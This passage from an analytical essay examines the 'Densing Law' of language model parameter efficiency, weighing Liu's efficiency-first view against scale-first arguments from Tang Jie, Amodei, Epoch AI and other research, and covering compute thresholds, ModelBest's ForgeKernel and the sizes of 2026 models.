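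Efficiency gains also weaken rules based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations takes 3 × 10²⁴ and falls below the threshold. A regulator can lower the threshold, but each reduction brings more developers under the rule.

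The Densing Law does not show how fast this happens, because it leaves out training compute. According to Epoch AI, the amount of training text per parameter in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Zhang and colleagues' comparison at equal training compute is more relevant. Its clear gains were in the hardest mathematics, so compute thresholds may go out of date quickly for some abilities and slowly for others. They probably go out of date quickly for hacking, which depends heavily on reasoning.

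Liu does not appear to have addressed this problem. The paper presents wider access as a benefit, and the staff letter discusses privacy and the safety of mine workers but not misuse. His preference for on-device models makes the problem harder. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can watch for abuse and close an account, but it can do neither when the model runs offline on someone else's device, so the privacy Liu promises users would also protect attackers.

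### The law as a forecast

Liu's group also presents the law as a planning tool. Xiao and colleagues want developers to consider it when deciding how much to spend on a model. A carmaker could likewise use it to choose a chip today for a car that goes on sale in 18 months. By then, the same chip will run a model with 35 times the effective size if density doubles every 3.5 months, but only three times if it doubles every 11 months. A plan based on the wrong rate would leave the car with far too little memory or far too much.

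Using MMLU scores alone, Xiao and colleagues estimate that density doubled about every 144 days before ChatGPT appeared and about every 95 days afterwards. They attribute the acceleration to greater investment and the growing number of good open models. They expect the trend to last for "a considerable period" because they expect the investment to continue. Forecasts based on the law therefore depend partly on future spending.

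### AI that builds AI

The 2024 paper also suggests that AGI could do its own research and make density rise even faster. This idea has since become central to Liu's outlook. In late 2024 he proposed building a "lithography machine" for language models, a tool that would produce them as precisely as chip factories print circuits. In early 2025 ModelBest began to ask whether AI could build that tool, according to *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？*, an admiring contributor's column on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). In December 2025 Liu said he expected AI to build AI. ModelBest started work on ForgeTrain, a training framework written by AI, in March 2026, and the column reports that the company has used it to train its MiniCPM models since May.

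At a Beijing conference in June 2026, Liu compared AI that makes AI, which he called the mark of the intelligence revolution, to the machines that made machines at the height of the industrial revolution. Other speakers were more cautious, according to *AI制造AI？* (2026), a short report in the newspaper 华夏时报 (China Times). Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, said that the best models still trail the best researchers in forming hypotheses and in research taste. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University doubted that a weak system could improve itself in a closed environment. Zhu Jun of Tsinghua argued that a model cannot keep improving without new information from outside, which he would get through contact with the real world.

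ModelBest's main public evidence came in the autumn. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which Liu co-authored, describes a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a chip. Experts can spend months on a difficult one. In ForgeKernel, one AI agent designs how the calculation should use the chip, and a second writes the code. The system tests each version and returns to the design when progress stalls. It also saves its findings about the hardware for later tasks.

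In a public demonstration on 30 and 31 October, ForgeKernel spent 22.5 hours trying to beat FlashMLA, a kernel library by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its first working version took 1,834 microseconds and its last took 472, compared with 518 for FlashMLA. Chen and colleagues report that it matched or beat the reference code in 25 of the 29 test cases on Nvidia chips and was 10 percent faster on average across all 29. They counted the best run for each case, so a typical run would do worse. ForgeKernel did not normally see the reference's source code, but it could run the compiled program, time it and take it apart.

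These results are impressive, but their effect on Liu's trend is small so far. A 10 percent saving equals about two weeks of progress at the Densing Law's rate. The saving for a whole model is smaller, because the improved kernels account for only part of its running time. If they take up 30 percent of that time, making them 10 percent faster speeds up the model by less than 3 percent. Faster kernels also leave density unchanged, since the model keeps the same parameters and scores. They could raise density indirectly by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

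The founders go further in their August letter, writing that models' self-improvement is already accelerating the density curve. They give no figures, and the last published estimate of the doubling time, which predates this work, showed no acceleration. ForgeKernel doesn't yet show ModelBest's small models improving themselves, because both of its agents run on large models from Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.1 designs the kernels and Claude Opus 5 writes them.

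## Do efficiency gains replace scale or depend on it?

Liu and people who put scale first agree that both scale and efficiency matter. They disagree about what developers should do with efficiency gains, and about whether those gains are possible without large models and large amounts of compute.

### The case for scale

Tang Jie (唐杰), a Tsinghua professor like Liu, founded Zhipu, which develops the GLM models and has invested in ModelBest. On 19 August 2026 he published an essay on X, "Thoughts About Scaling Law", which begins "Scaling, but not only of parameters" (reposted by Wolf, 2026).

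In *智谱创始人唐杰聊Scaling Law*, 张 summarises Tang's history of scaling laws. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI concluded that parameters should grow faster than training text, by a ratio of about 2.7 to 1, and developers built a series of enormous models. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found that a given amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Tang calls the race to a trillion parameters a detour that the whole field took. He adds that the 2022 result ignores the cost of running a model, which for a popular one far exceeds the cost of training it. Developers therefore now train smaller models for longer. Llama-2-7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Gemma-2-9B on about 889.

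Liu could agree with all of this, but Tang also argues that parameter count is a poor measure of intelligence. He says that in a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters limits how much the model can know, while how far it can reason depends on the parameters active for each token and the effective depth of the calculation. An AI-generated column on TMTPost reduced this to a cruder slogan, "FLOPs are intelligence, parameters are knowledge", where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The column also gives a useful example from 2021. Google's Switch-Base had far more parameters than its T5-Base but did about the same arithmetic per token. Switch-Base scored 6.2 points higher on trivia answered from memory and 2.7 points lower on a science reasoning test.

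Tang's main evidence is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time. Zhipu added a month of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. The model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 53 to 60. Tang had reason to emphasise this because critics were asking why Zhipu had not trained a new base model. Still, the result complicates Liu's case, because Zhipu used more compute to get more ability per parameter.

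Tang has not given up on larger models either. He told a Beijing conference in January that Zhipu would probably keep scaling and that America's lead might be widening, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). In September the company said on a conference call that model developers must stay committed to scaling. In Zhipu's example of a 30-billion-yuan investment in computing, reported in 钛媒体's *智谱披露算力Scaling模型*, the company would use 40 percent of the capacity for training and research and sell the rest to customers. Because GLM-5.3 is cheap to run, Zhipu calculates that the share it sells could earn up to 40 billion yuan a year if customers use all of it. Revenue from an efficient model can in this way fund more scaling.

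In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers put the savings from efficiency gains into training smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources", because a more intelligent model is worth so much to them. He made the argument in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had come close to American models at a much lower training cost. In his hypothetical example, $10 million buys a model that solves 40 percent of important coding tasks, and $100 million buys one that solves 60 percent. An innovation that doubles efficiency cuts those prices to $5 million and $50 million. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he predicted that several companies would soon make models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply while spending much more on stronger ones.

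Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and his company sells frontier models. Still, his account of how developers behave is consistent with Zhipu's plan, and it explains why budgets have kept rising while the cost of a given ability has fallen.

Liu argues that density makes scaling sustainable. Xiao and colleagues call for a "green scaling law", under which developers would aim for the highest density rather than the highest score. They object that Llama-3.1-405B needs hundreds of times the computing resources of other models. They are recommending a goal for developers, whereas Amodei is describing how developers behave. A denser recipe would reduce energy use only if developers didn't put all the savings into a bigger model.

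### Density and the cost of training

Density is a poor measure of the compute used in training. Xiao and colleagues attribute its rise largely to more and better training text, and training on more text takes more compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about 11 times as many as training it on 1.4 trillion.

Two of Meta's models show that a smaller model can outscore a larger one on a benchmark without using less training compute. Llama-3-8B scored about 67 percent on MMLU, compared with 63 percent for Llama-1-65B, which has eight times as many parameters. Training Llama-1-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, and training Llama-3-8B took roughly a third more. But Llama-3-8B uses about 114 billion fewer operations on every token it processes, which offsets the extra training compute after 1.5 trillion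 tokens and makes it worthwhile for a popular model.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given prediction error halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate comes from fitting a scaling law, in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year, to results from 231 models published in that period.

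This is compatible with much faster growth in density. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the rates of improvement add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months and the parameters needed halve every 3.5 months, the text needed would have to double every six months. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different periods and tests, but it matches developers' practice of making models smaller by training them on far more text.

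Ho and colleagues also attribute 60 to 95 percent of past progress to larger models and more data. Better use of parameters, the quantity closest to density, accounts for only 0.6 to 4.9 percent in the pairs of models they compared. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, for example, they attribute 57 percent of the improvement to more parameters and less than 1 percent to better use of them. The split is uncertain because developers introduced better methods and larger models at the same time. The study's data also end in 2023, when the Densing Law's data begin. For the decade before that, however, the study strongly supports the scale-first view.

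### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some efficiency gains also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the components of a small modern Transformer one at a time with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, the newer components and the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

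They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. It reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute of 2023 models, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, a better balance between parameters and text adds a factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every size add 2.6. Multiplied together, these make training about 3,360 times more efficient. The first two gains, which grow with scale, account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the whole gain might be about 20-fold.

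The 352-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training text, which Liu's group considers the main source of density, and they included no innovations after 2023. Their results are therefore better evidence about the history of model design than about the small models of the past three years.

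They also show that a rate of progress can depend entirely on the reference model. If developers build ever larger mixture-of-experts models, efficiency rises 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary dense Transformers. Density is also measured against a reference model. Xiao and colleagues chose a modern Transformer, so the earlier switch from LSTMs does not inflate their trend, but a different reference could still change the doubling time.

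Efficiency gains that grow with scale are hard to discover in small experiments, which puts developers with little compute at a disadvantage. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the January conference that American companies may have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones and put much of it into next-generation research. He said Alibaba used most of its own compute to meet existing commitments. But he also thought that scarcity forces engineers to fit algorithms and hardware together more carefully, according to ChinaTalk.

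Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. For efficiency, Gundlach's team estimates gains of 2.1-fold a year, Ho and colleagues estimate 2.8-fold, and Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency therefore accounts for about 34, 42 or 50 percent of the combined growth, depending on the estimate, and is not the larger contributor under any of them. These estimates mostly leave out gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Including those gains could raise or lower efficiency's share, because the methods also use a lot of compute.

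### Do better recipes favour large models?

If better recipes work by raising the exponent α, as Xiao and colleagues say, large models benefit most. Raising it to α′ gives an effective size of N^(α′/α), and dividing by N gives the density:

density = N^(α′/α − 1)

This grows with N, which conflicts with the assumption that one recipe has one density.

The conflict is small at first. For a 4-billion-parameter model to have a density of 3, α′ must be about 5 percent larger than α. A 400-billion-parameter model built with the same recipe would then have a density of about 3.8. When the small model reaches a density of 30, the large one would have a density of 61. Density would also grow faster at the larger size, doubling every 2.9 months instead of every 3.5. On this account, a developer who finds a better recipe has a good reason to build a bigger model with it.

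The experiments support the equal-density assumption more than they support the claim about α. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern features of their Transformer with older ones, the exponent hardly changed. The modern features saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, as the assumption requires. The historical data cannot settle the matter, because Ho and colleagues found that statistical models with changing exponents fitted almost as well as their preferred one with fixed exponents. Neither study isolates the effect of better training text, which could be different.

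### Small models that learn from large ones

A developer can also make a small model from a large one. Pruning removes the parts of a model that seem least important. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If the best small models come from these methods, someone has to build the large models first.

Xiao and colleagues compared the densities of several compressed models with those of their originals. Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, all made from Llama-3.1-8B, were less dense than the original. Gemma-2-2B, which Google distilled from Gemma-2-27B, was also less dense than its original. Only Gemma-2-9B, distilled from the same model, was denser. The researchers suspect that developers did not train the other small models long enough after compressing them.

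The finding that compression usually lowered density seems to support Liu only in part, because a larger model helped to produce one of the best examples of the trend. That example, Gemma-2-9B, is one of two models listed with a density of about 3, the highest level reported in the paper. The comparison is too small to show how much the larger model contributed, because Google also trained Gemma-2-9B on a great deal of text.

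Developers can make an efficient model without distilling a larger one. Amodei writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, outscored the original GPT-4 on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price, and that Anthropic trained it without involving any larger or more expensive model. Large models can still help in less direct ways. Latent Space's *Death of Params* describes how Zhipu used AI agents to turn patterns from real work into training tasks for GLM-5.3 and to check that each task could be solved. A developer of small models could get good training material the same way, but the quality of the material would depend on how capable the agents were.

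This dependence need not make small models expensive, since the cost of one large model can be spread across the many small ones it teaches. The harder problem for Liu's argument is that distillation helps less with new abilities. It can teach a small model, at low cost, what a large model already does well, but it is less useful for tasks that no existing model can do.

### Investment and other exponential trends

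Density grew about 50 percent faster after ChatGPT appeared, which Xiao and colleagues attribute partly to greater investment. But at about the same time, developers began to train on far more text and to prepare their models for tests, which would raise measured density even if training methods improved no faster. If the investment explanation is right, though, the Densing Law depends partly on scale, because investors paid for much of this research expecting large models to be valuable. If that spending collapsed, small models would probably improve more slowly too.

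Neither METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, nor Meta measured density, although press coverage in April 2026 presented their work as confirmation of the Densing Law. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Meta compared how much training compute was needed to match an earlier model.

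These quantities can move in different directions. If a developer builds a model ten times larger that handles tasks twice as long, METR's measure doubles but density may fall. Llama-3-8B was much denser than Llama-1-65B but took more compute to train. With GLM-5.3, extra training raised scores without adding parameters. Better methods can improve all three measures, so the trends are compatible with Liu's general view that AI is becoming more efficient, but they cannot confirm that density doubles every 3.5 months.

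### Model size in 2026

Both sides could cite news from August 2026. A Reddit user tested coding agents on 21 software problems published after the models' training data ended. Qwen3.8-27B, running locally, fixed 12 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fixed 10, according to Latent Space. The user was promoting modified versions of the Qwen models, and a difference of two problems could easily be chance. Even so, on this small set, a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a well-equipped home computer was competitive with one of the best commercial models.

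The strongest general models were much larger. Latent Space put two leading open models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, at 2 to 3 trillion parameters. It cited estimates of 3 to 7 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable, which scored only 2 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. If those estimates are right, Chinese developers came close to the frontier with fewer parameters, but they still used trillions. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported the same month that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters to take the lead.
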